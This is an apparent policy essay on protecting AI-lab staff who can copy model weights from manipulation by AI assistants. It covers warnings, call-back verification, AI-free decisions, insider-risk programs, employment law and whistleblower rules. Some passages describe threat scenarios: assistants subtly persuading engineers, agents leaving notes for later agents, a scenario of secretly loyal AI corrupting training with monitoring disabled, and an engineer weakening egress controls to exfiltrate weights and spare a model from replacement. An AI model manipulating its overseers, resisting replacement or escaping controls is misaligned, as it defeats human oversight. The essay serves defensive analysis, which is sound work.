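Short warnings have done better than phishing training, at least in online experiments. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to an AI that tried to change their views on political questions. Some first read a paragraph explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Opinions moved by about 8 points out of 100 without the warning, and the warning reduced that movement by about 48 percent. Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable additional benefit.

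Whether halving the shift is enough depends on how dangerous the AI was without a warning. Suppose a warning also halves each person's chance of giving in to the AI, which the experiments didn't measure. If that chance was 25 percent without a warning, near the average estimate of the eight researchers surveyed by Levy and colleagues, the warning would lower the chance that at least one of five people gives in from 76 to 49 percent.

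Another approach is to warn people during the conversation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, pushed a brand or slipped in content they hadn't asked for. For some participants, a separate AI model monitored the conversation and displayed a warning when it detected manipulation. These participants followed 53.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7 percent in the group without protection.

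Neither briefing people beforehand nor giving them live warnings that required a written response had a significant effect in this experiment. With only about 30 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit. This may be why their briefing seemed to fail while the much larger study by Orchinik and Rand found that a warning in advance worked. The tasks also differed, as one involved resisting a political argument and the other rejecting a suggestion about a trip.

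Participants rarely recognized the manipulation. They could flag suspicious messages, but 80 percent flagged none of the manipulative ones. Live warnings made people less likely to comply but no more likely to flag messages. In the experiment by Lit and colleagues, by contrast, several people doubted a chatbot's security advice but followed it anyway. A laboratory that tests only whether its engineers can spot manipulation won't learn whether they would resist it.

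Rehearsal might help close this gap. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people need practice with the ways AI goes wrong, because knowing facts about them isn't enough. The idea comes from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961. According to the theory, exposure to weak versions of an argument helps people resist stronger ones later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. In a rehearsal, an assistant could spend an afternoon trying to talk the engineer into a mock copy. She could then see what it had left out and practice stopping the request. The idea is plausible, but the argument for it is conceptual and doesn't rest on a trial with people like her.

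### How long does the protection last?

The experiments with warnings measured effects immediately after the conversation, so the best evidence on how long such protection lasts comes from research on misinformation. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, ran five experiments with 11,759 participants. In one, people read a text that prepared them for a misleading petition about climate science. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. When people read the text again on day eight, the effect on day 29 was 0.48, though the difference from a single reading wasn't statistically significant.

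How long the effect lasted also depended on the format. Videos could still have an effect after a month, while the effect of an online game was no longer significant after nine days. How much people remembered predicted lasting resistance better than their motivation to resist did. The American Psychological Association says in a consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, that protection lasts at least a week, and up to three months or more with brief reminders.

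The benefits of other kinds of help fade faster. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a study in three countries, compared a chatbot, links and static information as ways to help people judge claims, and found no benefit from any of them one week later.

These results suggest reminding people every few weeks or, better, just before a critical decision. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people stop noticing repeated warnings, although changing how the warnings look slows this down. A warning that appears only for unusual requests should stay noticeable for longer than one attached to every message.

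### "Think Before You Link"

Officials already receive briefings about manipulation by foreign spies. Britain launched a campaign called "Think Before You Link" across its civil service in April 2021, after hostile states had used fake profiles on networking sites to approach people with access to secrets. *Think Before You Link* (2021), from CPNI, then the government's center for protective security, puts the campaign's reach at over 450,000 civil servants. CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), still offers the material.

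NPSA's *Think before you link*, a briefing pack for senior managers, explains that spies look for people who mention a security clearance or sensitive work, then offer them "unique" business opportunities. It advises staff to remember four Rs: recognize the profile, realize the potential threat, report it to the security manager, and remove the contact. A campaign runs for 12 weeks, with posters, wallet cards and talks. Managers then count the reports and run surveys or focus groups.

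It is hard to tell how well this works. CPNI's figure counts the civil servants the campaign reached, but doesn't show whether any of them turned down a fake recruiter. Reports of suspicious profiles are more useful, but they can rise because staff have become more alert or because spies are making more approaches. In 2025, University of Portsmouth researchers surveyed 2,000 people who used social media for their careers. The university's *Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause* (2025) reports that more than half weren't confident they could spot a fake profile, and concludes that relying on people to police themselves isn't working well. But the survey didn't compare people who had received the briefing with people who hadn't.

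The approaches have continued. In November 2025, the security service MI5 issued an alert about recruiters' LinkedIn profiles that it considered fronts for Chinese espionage, according to PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*. China's embassy called the allegations fabricated. NDTV's *MI5 warns UK lawmakers of Chinese spies posing as headhunters on LinkedIn* reports that the government responded to the alert by promising new security briefings for political parties and election candidates.

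The four Rs would help the engineer with a stranger who uses AI to pose as a recruiter. They would help less with her own assistant, because she recognizes it and can't remove it from her work. A version for AI would have to start by examining the request, for example by checking whether it would have her do something unusual, hurry, or keep a colleague out of it.

### Checking who is speaking

In out-of-band verification, the person who receives a request confirms it through a separate channel that the requester doesn't control, so nobody has to spot a fake. If the engineer gets a message that appears to be from her manager, asking for a copy, she calls him on the number in the staff directory, not the one in the message. She should start the call herself, because a caller can fake the number on her screen. She should also say where the copy is going, so that he confirms the action as well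 as his identity.

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. He suspected phishing until he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, but were all AI-generated fakes. He made 15 transfers totalling about $25 million, and discovered the fraud when he contacted head office. If he had done so before paying, he would probably have stopped it. The fraudsters controlled the whole call, so the familiar faces on it were not independent confirmations.

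Six months later, an executive at Ferrari received messages and then a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The caller wanted help with a confidential deal. The executive noticed something odd in the voice. When he asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

A shared question like this is quick and needs no equipment, but its answer must be something an attacker can't look up. If Vigna had recommended the book in a company email, an attacker who could read that email could have answered the question, and so could an AI assistant able to search the company's messages. A code word agreed in person is safer, as long as nobody writes it down where the assistant can find it.

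Impostors have also targeted the US government. In May 2025, news outlets reported that someone had posed as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in messages and calls to senators, governors and business executives. Some of the calls sounded like her. Some recipients became suspicious when the impostor asked questions about the president whose answers Wiles should have known. The following month, someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted at least five people through the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers. The FBI warned about such campaigns in May and again in December. It advised people to find the official's number independently and call it, and to agree on a secret word with their families.

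If employees skip one in ten call-backs, the procedure can't stop more than 90 percent of fake requests, however reliable the calls are. The impostor may ask them to skip the call, often claiming to be in a hurry or unable to talk. It is therefore better if the system won't release a payment or a copy until someone has recorded the call-back.

### A genuine source can be wrong

Verification confirms who sent a request, but not whether it is a good idea. If an AI assistant has convinced the engineer's manager that the backup site is safe, he will sincerely confirm the request when she calls him on the right number. The copy will then go to the wrong place even though she followed the procedure correctly.

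| Check | A stranger imitates her manager | An AI has misled her real manager | Her own assistant gives bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back to a known number | Exposes the stranger | Manager confirms the request | No false identity to expose |
| Shared question | Exposes the stranger unless the answer has leaked | Manager answers correctly | No false identity to expose |
| Looking up the site's owner in an independent register | Exposes a false claim about the owner | Exposes a false claim about the owner | Exposes a false claim about the owner |

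In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a persuasive chatbot. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among participants who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label saying they were talking to an AI. The label gave participants almost no new information, since at least 98 percent in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

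A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions to argue for the policy and hide that it was doing so. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. Knowing the chatbot's goal helped much more than knowing that it was a chatbot.

A laboratory could show its engineers the instructions it gives their assistant, which would expose a human attacker who had tampered with them. It wouldn't expose a misaligned assistant whose goal came from training, because the instructions would look harmless. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that a disclosure can mislead, since it depends on what the operator chooses to report, and that people may get used to disclosures.

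### Deciding without AI

If neither the engineer nor her manager can reliably tell good advice from bad, the laboratory can keep AI out of the final decision. Before approving an unusual copy, the approvers could close the assistant, read the original documents and each write down their own view before discussing it.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on bad AI recommendations if they had to commit to an answer before seeing them. This worked more reliably than explaining the AI's reasoning. But in another study they cite, three measures of this type failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 participants who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

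Working without AI also means losing good advice. Let *m*₀ be the chance of an honest mistake without the assistant, *m*₁ the lower chance with it, and *s* the chance that it sways her if it tries. Let *D* be how many times more damage a manipulated decision does than an honest mistake. Ignoring any manipulation that happened earlier, the AI-free decision is better if the chance that the assistant is trying to manipulate her is greater than

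(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*sD* − *m*₁)

Suppose an AI assistant reduces the rate of honest mistakes by someone with critical access from 4 percent to 2 percent, but has a 25 percent chance of swaying her if it tries to manipulate her. If a manipulated decision does as much damage as an honest mistake, she should work without the assistant only if the chance that it tries is above about 9 percent. If a manipulated decision does ten times as much damage, because the AI picks the most harmful moment, the threshold falls to about 0.8 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why it makes sense to exclude AI from decisions about copying model weights but not from decisions about routine code.

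Deliberating without AI works best against quick attempts at persuasion. If an assistant has spent six months casting doubt on a security rule, the engineer who uses it will still have that doubt when she deliberates without it. The approvers also need the original documents, not the assistant's summary of them.

### A second model and a shorter memory

The engineer could keep using AI advice but get a second opinion from a model that another company built independently. The AI Watchdog experiment offers some support for this because its warnings came from a separate model, but people still followed more than half of the manipulative recommendations. The second model can also be wrong. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which a faulty monitor steered people away from accurate information. If the two models disagree, it is therefore best to consult the documents without assuming that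 either model is right. As with two human approvers, the benefit depends on whether the models make mistakes independently.

A laboratory can also limit what the assistant remembers about the engineer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite several studies in which AI was more persuasive when it had information about the person, but the large study of political persuasion by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that personalization mattered less than how developers trained and prompted the model. Deleting personal details probably won't make the assistant much less persuasive in a single conversation. But it might matter more over months, because an assistant that starts afresh each day can't easily remember which arguments worked on her the day before.

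The assistant could still leave notes for itself in shared files, much as an agent in AISI's July 2026 tests left messages that later agents used. So the company would have to control where the assistant can write as well as what it stores about the engineer. Even if the company deleted the assistant's memory, she would still remember the times it was right.

An assistant that forgets everything is also much less useful. A sensible compromise would be to let it remember the project's code and documents but not the engineer's worries, friendships or opinions about company rules. The line won't always be clear, because a record of her past decisions helps the project but also reveals how to persuade her.

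### The CIA's AI coworkers

Some organizations plan to use AI in the decisions that a defender would want to protect. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would build AI coworkers into its analytic platforms within the next couple of years. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) quotes him as saying they would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards." Key judgments are the main conclusions of an intelligence report, which may reach the president.

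Graves points out that an AI may influence an analyst even if she writes her own conclusion before opening its draft, because it also selects, ranks and summarizes the reports she reads. If it has left out the most important report, she reaches her conclusion without it.

Graves compares this with Israel's failure to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. Israeli intelligence had many warnings, but it assumed that Egypt wouldn't attack before achieving air superiority and that Syria wouldn't attack alone, so analysts gave too little weight to evidence of war preparations. An AI that favors one interpretation could cause the same mistake without inventing any facts.

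After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small red team, a unit that argues against the prevailing assessment. A red team could give the CIA's analysts some protection if its members were human, read the raw reports themselves and didn't use the analysts' AI. But the Israeli unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas attacked and again took Israel by surprise. A red team needs the power to delay a decision or force someone to answer its objections, because otherwise a confident majority can ignore it.

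Red teams also take up experts' time, so an agency can't assign one to every report. For reports without a red team, Graves recommends recording which AI systems had access to which data and which reports they helped shape. If an agency later finds that a system was distorting its analysis, it can use these records to identify which judgments to reopen. The records help officials revise an estimate, but they don't help once officials have ordered a military strike because of it.

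### Do people who distrust AI fall behind?

One objection is that people who distrust AI will do worse work than colleagues who use it freely. A laboratory that slows down its engineers may fall behind a competitor, and an analyst who ignores her AI coworker may miss a report that it would have found. Managers may then promote the people who trust AI most and give them the most important decisions.

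Training doesn't have to make people distrust AI in general. In the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, the warning lowered trust in generative AI by only 0.8 points out of 100, which wasn't statistically significant. That is encouraging, but trust reported in a survey doesn't show whether people would use good advice from an AI. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning also made people resist an AI trying to persuade them of something beneficial.

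The stronger reply is that limits on AI need to cover only a few decisions. If 20 of a laboratory's 1,000 copy requests a year are for a new destination, and two approvers each spend an hour on each of those 20 without AI, the work takes 40 hours a year. The engineer can use her assistant for everything else and hardly fall behind anyone.

This works because her critical decisions are rare and easy to identify. It works less well for a research director whose view of a safety program forms over a year of conversations with AI, or for an analyst who reads AI summaries every day. Closing the assistant for any single hour would not remove most of its influence on either of them. They would need to work regularly with original sources, for example by reading a random sample of the reports that the AI left out. Two hours a week of this would take about 5 percent of a CIA analyst's working time,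 much more than the engineer gives up.

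## What do these programs cost the people in them, and who oversees them?

Reading original sources takes an analyst a few hours a week, but a nuclear-style program would be a much heavier burden. People in those programs give the organization access to their medical records, answer a psychologist's questions, accept scrutiny of their off-duty behavior, and can be taken off sensitive work because of a prescription. If an AI laboratory copied all this, its staff might hide their problems, which would make them easier to manipulate.

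### Do people avoid care to protect their jobs?

There seems to be no public survey of whether nuclear-certified staff would report psychological symptoms. The closest comparison may be airline pilots, who also need a medical certificate to keep working. In an anonymous online survey of 1,220 pilots, *Mental health of airline pilots in France* found that 28.3 percent didn't want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms, for fear of losing the certificate. But 54 percent said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that doing so wouldn't affect their careers. If laboratory staff felt the same way, about 14 of 50 would be unwilling to confide in the program's doctor.

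People who want a security clearance have similar worries. In research by the defense contractor Leidos, 15 percent of prospective applicants had avoided treatment because they might have to report it (Defense One, 2023). That is about 45 of the 300 people sampled, according to FEDagent's *Stigmas Still Exist Around Mental Health and Security Clearance Process*. About 44 percent of military personnel in general worry that their leaders would treat them differently if they sought mental health care, according to a 2026 review, *Alcohol Use and Operational Readiness in the U.S. Active-duty Military*.

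The fear of being penalized for seeking care looks exaggerated for clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which makes clearance decisions, has analyzed nearly 100,000 cases going back to 2012. Its chief psychologist for these decisions told Military Times (2023) that it found nobody who had lost or been denied a clearance simply for seeking care. However, a condition that comes to light in treatment can still count against someone, and clearance holders must report certain diagnoses (ClearanceJobs, 2022). The fear is more reasonable in a reliability program, where a medicine that causes drowsiness can lead to a suspension. The 2026 review also cites research in which service members who sought treatment were more likely to be discharged, though they may have had more serious problems to begin with.

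The government has tried reassurance and confidentiality. Since 2022, DCSA has held more briefings and webinars to tell people that they won't lose their clearance for getting treatment. In 2023, the military began letting people who meet certain criteria refer themselves for care without their commander being notified. The Brandon Act also lets service members get a mental health evaluation confidentially. Confidentiality probably helps more than reassurance, because it doesn't depend on people believing their employer. Soldiers used the confidential alcohol treatment that the Army began testing in 2009, but the Army never expanded the pilot widely.

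An AI laboratory has a further reason to worry about this, because an engineer who is afraid to see a doctor may describe her problems to a chatbot instead. That would leave her without human help and give a manipulative system information it could use to influence her. The laboratory could pay for counseling by an outside provider that tells the laboratory nothing unless someone is in immediate danger. It could also let approvers hand over their duties for a week without giving a reason.

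### What may a private laboratory lawfully do?

The nuclear programs get their powers from federal rules, and a private company can't give itself the same powers by writing a policy. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test. A private laboratory may request one while it investigates a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, if the employee had access to what was lost and the laboratory reasonably suspects her. It can't fire her over the result, or for refusing the test, without other evidence. The act exempts the government, which may also test some contractors' staff. The Department of Energy, for example, requires people in certain posts to undergo a counterintelligence evaluation at least every five years, and the evaluation may include a polygraph.

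The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical questions according to when the employer asks them. A laboratory can't ask about an applicant's health before it offers her a job. After the offer, it may require a medical examination if everyone entering the same type of job must take one. Once she works there, an examination must be related to her job and necessary for the business, so the laboratory usually needs evidence of a problem first. An annual psychological interview for every approver would therefore be legally risky. In 2005, a federal appeals court ruled that the MMPI, a widely used personality test, was a medical examination because it can reveal mental illness. A test of how well engineers reject bad advice from an AI would be easier to defend, as long as it measured a work skill.

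The act doesn't treat tests for illegal drugs as medical examinations, but California's constitution protects employees' privacy against private companies too. In 1990, a state appeals court upheld a verdict for Barbara Luck, a computer programmer whom a railroad had fired for refusing an unannounced drug test. The court didn't accept that hers was a safety job. A laboratory could argue that a job with the ability to copy a model's weights is different, but it might lose.

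Background checks are legal under certain conditions. In California, an employer that buys an investigative report from an outside firm must tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get her written permission and let her request a copy. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't be shown to a candidate. It suggests that the federal government could keep the sensitive information and send the laboratory only a recommendation. This would protect secrets, but an engineer who never sees the evidence against her can't correct mistakes in it.

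California also bars employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or fire workers, under a law the governor signed in 2026 (Hale, 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). Software that flags unusual access requests can still help a laboratory, but a person should decide what happens to the employee.

Germany gives employees more say over monitoring. If staff have elected a works council, the company needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behavior. In 2017, the Federal Labor Court threw out evidence from software that had secretly recorded a web developer's every keystroke, because the employer had no concrete suspicion of serious wrongdoing when it installed the program. The European Union's AI Act also bans AI that reads employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except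 for medical or safety reasons. Germany allows reliability checks on nuclear plant workers under a law written for nuclear plants, so the state would probably need new legislation to vet AI staff in the same way.

The measures most useful against AI persuasion are also the easiest to adopt in both places. Requiring two approvers, keeping an independent register of backup sites and giving fewer people access can all be done without medical records. Logging the assistant's messages raises more legal questions in Germany, but a limited system that employees know about and the works council has approved should have a good chance of being allowed.

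### Should laboratories scrutinize foreign nationals?

In late 2026, some campaigners and politicians wanted to focus on employees' nationality. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information. According to Mint, she argued that a spy could do harm just by learning what a company is working on and who its partners are, without stealing a model.

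Eleven US senators had made a more detailed case in January, when they asked the Energy Department to bar Chinese citizens from its national laboratories. According to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*, they argued that Chinese law obliges citizens to support the country's intelligence work, that Beijing intimidates people overseas, and that the department can't properly vet so many people. About 3,200 Chinese nationals had received clearance to work at the laboratories in the 2024 fiscal year. The concern about intimidation is reasonable, because a threat to an engineer's parents could coerce her even if she has no wish to betray anyone. That is a reason to offer her protection and a safe way to report the threat. She is less likely to report it if she would lose her job for doing so.

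The number of spies is much harder to estimate. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said he was 90 percent sure that China already had spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* reports that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. Coxon had worked on training models, so his estimate didn't come from a counterintelligence investigation. Even if he is right, a laboratory couldn't use his estimate to work out which employees to suspect.

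Critics point first to discrimination. US civil rights law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and immigration law protects citizens and many permanent residents from discrimination by citizenship status. There are exceptions for certain government requirements, but they don't cover a laboratory that simply prefers Americans.

A broad ban would also drive away talent. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. In November 2026, a former OpenAI engineer claimed that Anthropic doesn't like hiring Chinese people. VietTimes' *Cựu kỹ sư OpenAI cáo buộc Anthropic* reports that the company still recruits graduates of Chinese universities, but that researcher Yao Shunyu left for Google DeepMind partly because of statements he considered anti-Chinese.

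A ban can suddenly disrupt work. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide and kept its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30.

Checks for foreign ties also produce errors. Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reports that the Pentagon turned to automated screening after an inspector found that two people were overseeing 27,000 research awards. University representatives said that AI-assisted assessments had already led to false conclusions about work with China. Some academics feared a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic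 Chinese scientists and then dropped nearly all the charges.

Nationality is also a poor way to decide whom this kind of program should protect. If 50 people with critical access resembled the leading researchers in the estimate, up to 35 of them would attract extra scrutiny. An engineer's nationality doesn't show how she would respond to her AI assistant. The OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder, who has pleaded not guilty, is a Saudi citizen and a permanent US resident. US export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, so checks based on those rules would not have flagged him.

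Just Security proposes matching the vetting to each person's access. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their legal status and government watch lists. Those who test dangerous capabilities would also answer questions about regular travel, business ties and continuing contacts abroad, and the few who can move weights or disable safeguards would face the closest review. A laboratory could improve on this by applying the closest review to citizens with the same access, since citizens can also spy for foreign governments, as Chicago-born Robert Hanssen did when he spied on the FBI for Moscow.

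### When an employee changes her mind

A program that looks for changed beliefs would also find people who have changed their minds for good reasons. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his claim to nearly $2 million in equity because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes him as one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter in 2024. The signers complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared weren't illegal yet.

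A security officer might have seen warning signs in Kokotajlo, who had come to distrust his employer and was willing to accept a personal loss over it. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company says it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. An insider-risk file could give a company another explanation for a firing that outsiders can't check.

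California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing some employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

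But SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The security engineer probably qualifies, but a contractor who sees the same danger doesn't, nor does a colleague who works only on sales. The danger must also be to the public, so an employee who reports that the company is mistreating its model would have to look for protection elsewhere.

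Later laws may fill some of these gaps. From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have anonymous reporting channels and forbid retaliation, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. A bipartisan bill in Congress would also protect contractors and former employees, and would cover a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Its sponsor tried to speed it through the Senate in September, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

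A laboratory can reduce the conflict by restricting someone's access only for what she does or says she will do:

| What the engineer does | What the laboratory should do |
|---|---|
| Argues that the model may deserve moral consideration | Leave her access alone |
| Reports a danger to the attorney general | Leave her access alone and investigate the danger |
| Asks to copy the weights to a new site | Check the site, whatever her opinions |
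| Says she may copy the weights without permission | Suspend her approval rights and talk to her |
| Copies the weights without permission | Stop the copy and start disciplinary proceedings |

A laboratory deciding whether to remove an engineer's approval rights can test its decision by asking whether it would do the same if she held the opposite opinion. An engineer who plans to skip a safety check because she finds the rules excessive should lose her approval rights as quickly as one who plans to skip it for the model's sake.

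A laboratory that responds only to what people do may notice an action too late to stop it. That is a good reason not to let anyone move the model weights alone and at once. If every copy needs a request, a second person and a delay, the laboratory can examine the request before any harm occurs. If a staff member can copy the weights instantly, it is better to change the system than to question her about her opinions.

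An AI may also persuade a whistleblower to raise a false alarm. Her report would waste an official's time, but the official can check it without a copy of the model's weights. The greater danger is that the laboratory's logs of the assistant's conversations reveal who is preparing a report. Reviewers should be able to open a conversation only for a listed reason, such as the assistant urging someone to skip a check, and they should be barred from telling a whistleblower's managers about a report she is planning.

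### Who checks the people in charge?

The staff of an insider-risk program can read private conversations, suspend approvers and choose whom to investigate, so they hold critical access themselves. An AI system could gain a great deal by misleading them. *Help wanted*, in The Straits Times, reports that AI companies have been hiring former intelligence officers for security work, most of them at salaries between $200,000 and $500,000. Their experience should help against spies, but someone still needs to check their decisions.

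A scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, shows how an executive could abuse such a program. The chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, wants its AI systems to be secretly loyal to him. He discusses the plan with a model that never refuses requests and keeps no logs, and becomes increasingly convinced it could work. Spies were recently found at the company, so he claims to be running a confidential investigation into insider threats and asks a few submissive employees for the access he lacks. With some monitoring switched off, copies of the model corrupt the training of the company's next systems. By the time the government creates an oversight committee, the AI systems advising it are already loyal to him.

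The story assumes, among other things, a ruthless chief executive, a single company far ahead of its rivals, and AI systems that reliably adopt the goals their developers give them. The group's members put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become a dictator at 2 to 20 percent, provided AI itself doesn't take over. These are guesses, and the wide range reflects how little is known. Even without the story's assumptions, any program that lets the boss demand secrecy and access in the name of security is open to the same abuse.

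The AI Futures Project also points out that an executive using a loyal AI looks the same from outside as one being exploited by an AI. Overseers don't have to tell which is happening if the rules stop the executive in both cases. The group recommends tamper-proof oversight of all employees at such companies. In the story, limiting the chief executive's permissions more tightly and requiring several people to approve access would have made his plan much harder to carry out.

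A board alone may not be enough. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. According to the roundup, he resigned on November 12 as the board reportedly prepared to remove him, and returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the board. The suspicion about her doesn't show that Huang gave anything away, but screening ordinary staff would not have addressed this kind of exposure.

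Outside oversight is starting to appear. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have independent auditors check each year whether they follow their own safety frameworks, with full reports to the state. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could notice a secret investigation sooner than an annual auditor would. But Anthropic chose to admit them, and an evaluator whose access depends on the chief executive is in a weak position to challenge him. It would be safer if only an outside body could remove the evaluators, and if they were automatically told of any request to switch off monitoring.

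### A right to appeal

Employees also need a way to challenge the program. The Energy Department's rule for nuclear staff offers one model. When a manager temporarily removes an employee from sensitive work, the employee must receive written notice, which can be an email, within five business days. If a more senior official then decides to revoke the employee's certification, that official must order a report giving the reasons. The employee can either ask the official to reconsider or request a hearing before an administrative judge in a separate office. Either side can ask an under secretary to review the judge's decision within 20 working days.

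A laboratory could borrow the sequence, because it lets managers act quickly and makes them justify themselves afterwards. The judge would have to come from outside the company, because even the department's version keeps the process within one organization. The hearing should also examine the AI assistant's messages, which may show that the employee was following its advice.

The department's rule has a gap that a laboratory shouldn't copy. If officials end someone's certification for administrative reasons, such as a change in her job's requirements, she has no right to a hearing. A manager who wanted to silence a critic could therefore redefine her job so that it no longer requires certification, without accusing her of anything. A laboratory should give a hearing to any engineer who loses her access within a year of raising a safety concern, whatever the stated reason.

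## How far does this turn a diffuse threat into a defensible perimeter?

Hearings, outside counseling and embedded evaluators cost money, and the program they accompany reduces employees' privacy. These sacrifices are justified only if an attacker has to get past the people in the program. If an AI system can reach the same goal through someone else, or without persuading anyone, a laboratory may protect 50 engineers well and still face almost as much risk as before.

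### Four conditions for a perimeter

A perimeter around people with critical access works only as far as four things are true:

- The defender can list the critical actions.
- Every route to those actions passes through known people.
- The list of people changes slowly enough for the defender to keep up.
- Somebody can see when a person on the list takes a critical action.

Any of these can fail on its own. A finance ministry may know exactly who drafts its budget but not which line will prove disastrous. A power company may list every dangerous command and then hire a contractor who can send all of them. The table gives a rough assessment for the laboratory staff, DNA reviewers, infrastructure operators and officials whom the proposal would protect. It covers two kinds of decision each for laboratory staff and officials.

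| Critical action | Can the defender list it? | Do all routes pass through known people? | Is the list stable? | Can others see it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | Yes | Mostly, apart from software flaws | Fairly | Usually, because the files are large |
| Setting a laboratory's safety strategy | In part | No | Fairly | Rarely |
| Clearing a flagged DNA order | Yes, for known dangers | Only where the law covers every supplier and buyer | Within one company | Yes, if someone reads the records |
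| Running a power grid or plant | Mostly | Not if outsiders can reach the controls remotely | No, because of shifts and contractors | At once, except for disabled protection systems |
| Ordering a military strike | Yes | Formally | Until the next election or posting | Yes, but perhaps too late |
| Making government policy | No | No | No | No, because a manipulated decision looks like any other |

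Weight transfers come closest to a defensible perimeter, but only if the laboratory carefully chooses which actions to guard. In an invented scenario by Levy and colleagues, a lead security engineer grows attached to his company's AI and wants to save it from replacement. The company requires two people to approve any transfer of weights, so he asks a colleague to approve a copy to the company's own cloud, supposedly for disaster recovery. The colleague agrees because the destination is approved infrastructure and the engineer is known for being careful. But weeks earlier the engineer had weakened the limits on what could leave that part of the cloud, and he now sends the weights on to his own server. The company guarded the transfer, but it should also have guarded any change to the controls themselves.

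Flagged DNA orders also come close to having a defensible perimeter, as long as the customer has to use a supplier that screens. But the US policy of November 2026 binds only recipients of federal funding, and a laboratory with its own DNA synthesizer doesn't need a supplier. The list of dangerous sequences can't include those that nobody has recognized as dangerous yet.

Control rooms fall in between. Engineers can work out which commands would wreck a turbine, but the people who can send them keep changing. If 1,000 control rooms each employ 20 operators and 15 percent leave every year, the defender has to train 3,000 new people a year to keep all the operators trained.

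Policy meets none of the four conditions. A minister can do harm through a law, an appointment or an unanswered letter, and often nobody can tell at the time which of these will matter.

### A simple model

Suppose a share *c* of the total risk from AI manipulation comes from manipulation of the people the program protects, and the program prevents a share *e* of that risk. The program then removes *c* × *e* of the total. If *c* is 60 percent and *e* is 70 percent, it removes 42 percent. Even if none of these people were ever manipulated, it would remove only 60 percent.

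| Share of risk that passes through protected people (*c*) | Removed if *e* = 50% | Removed if *e* = 70% | Removed if *e* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 14% | 18% |
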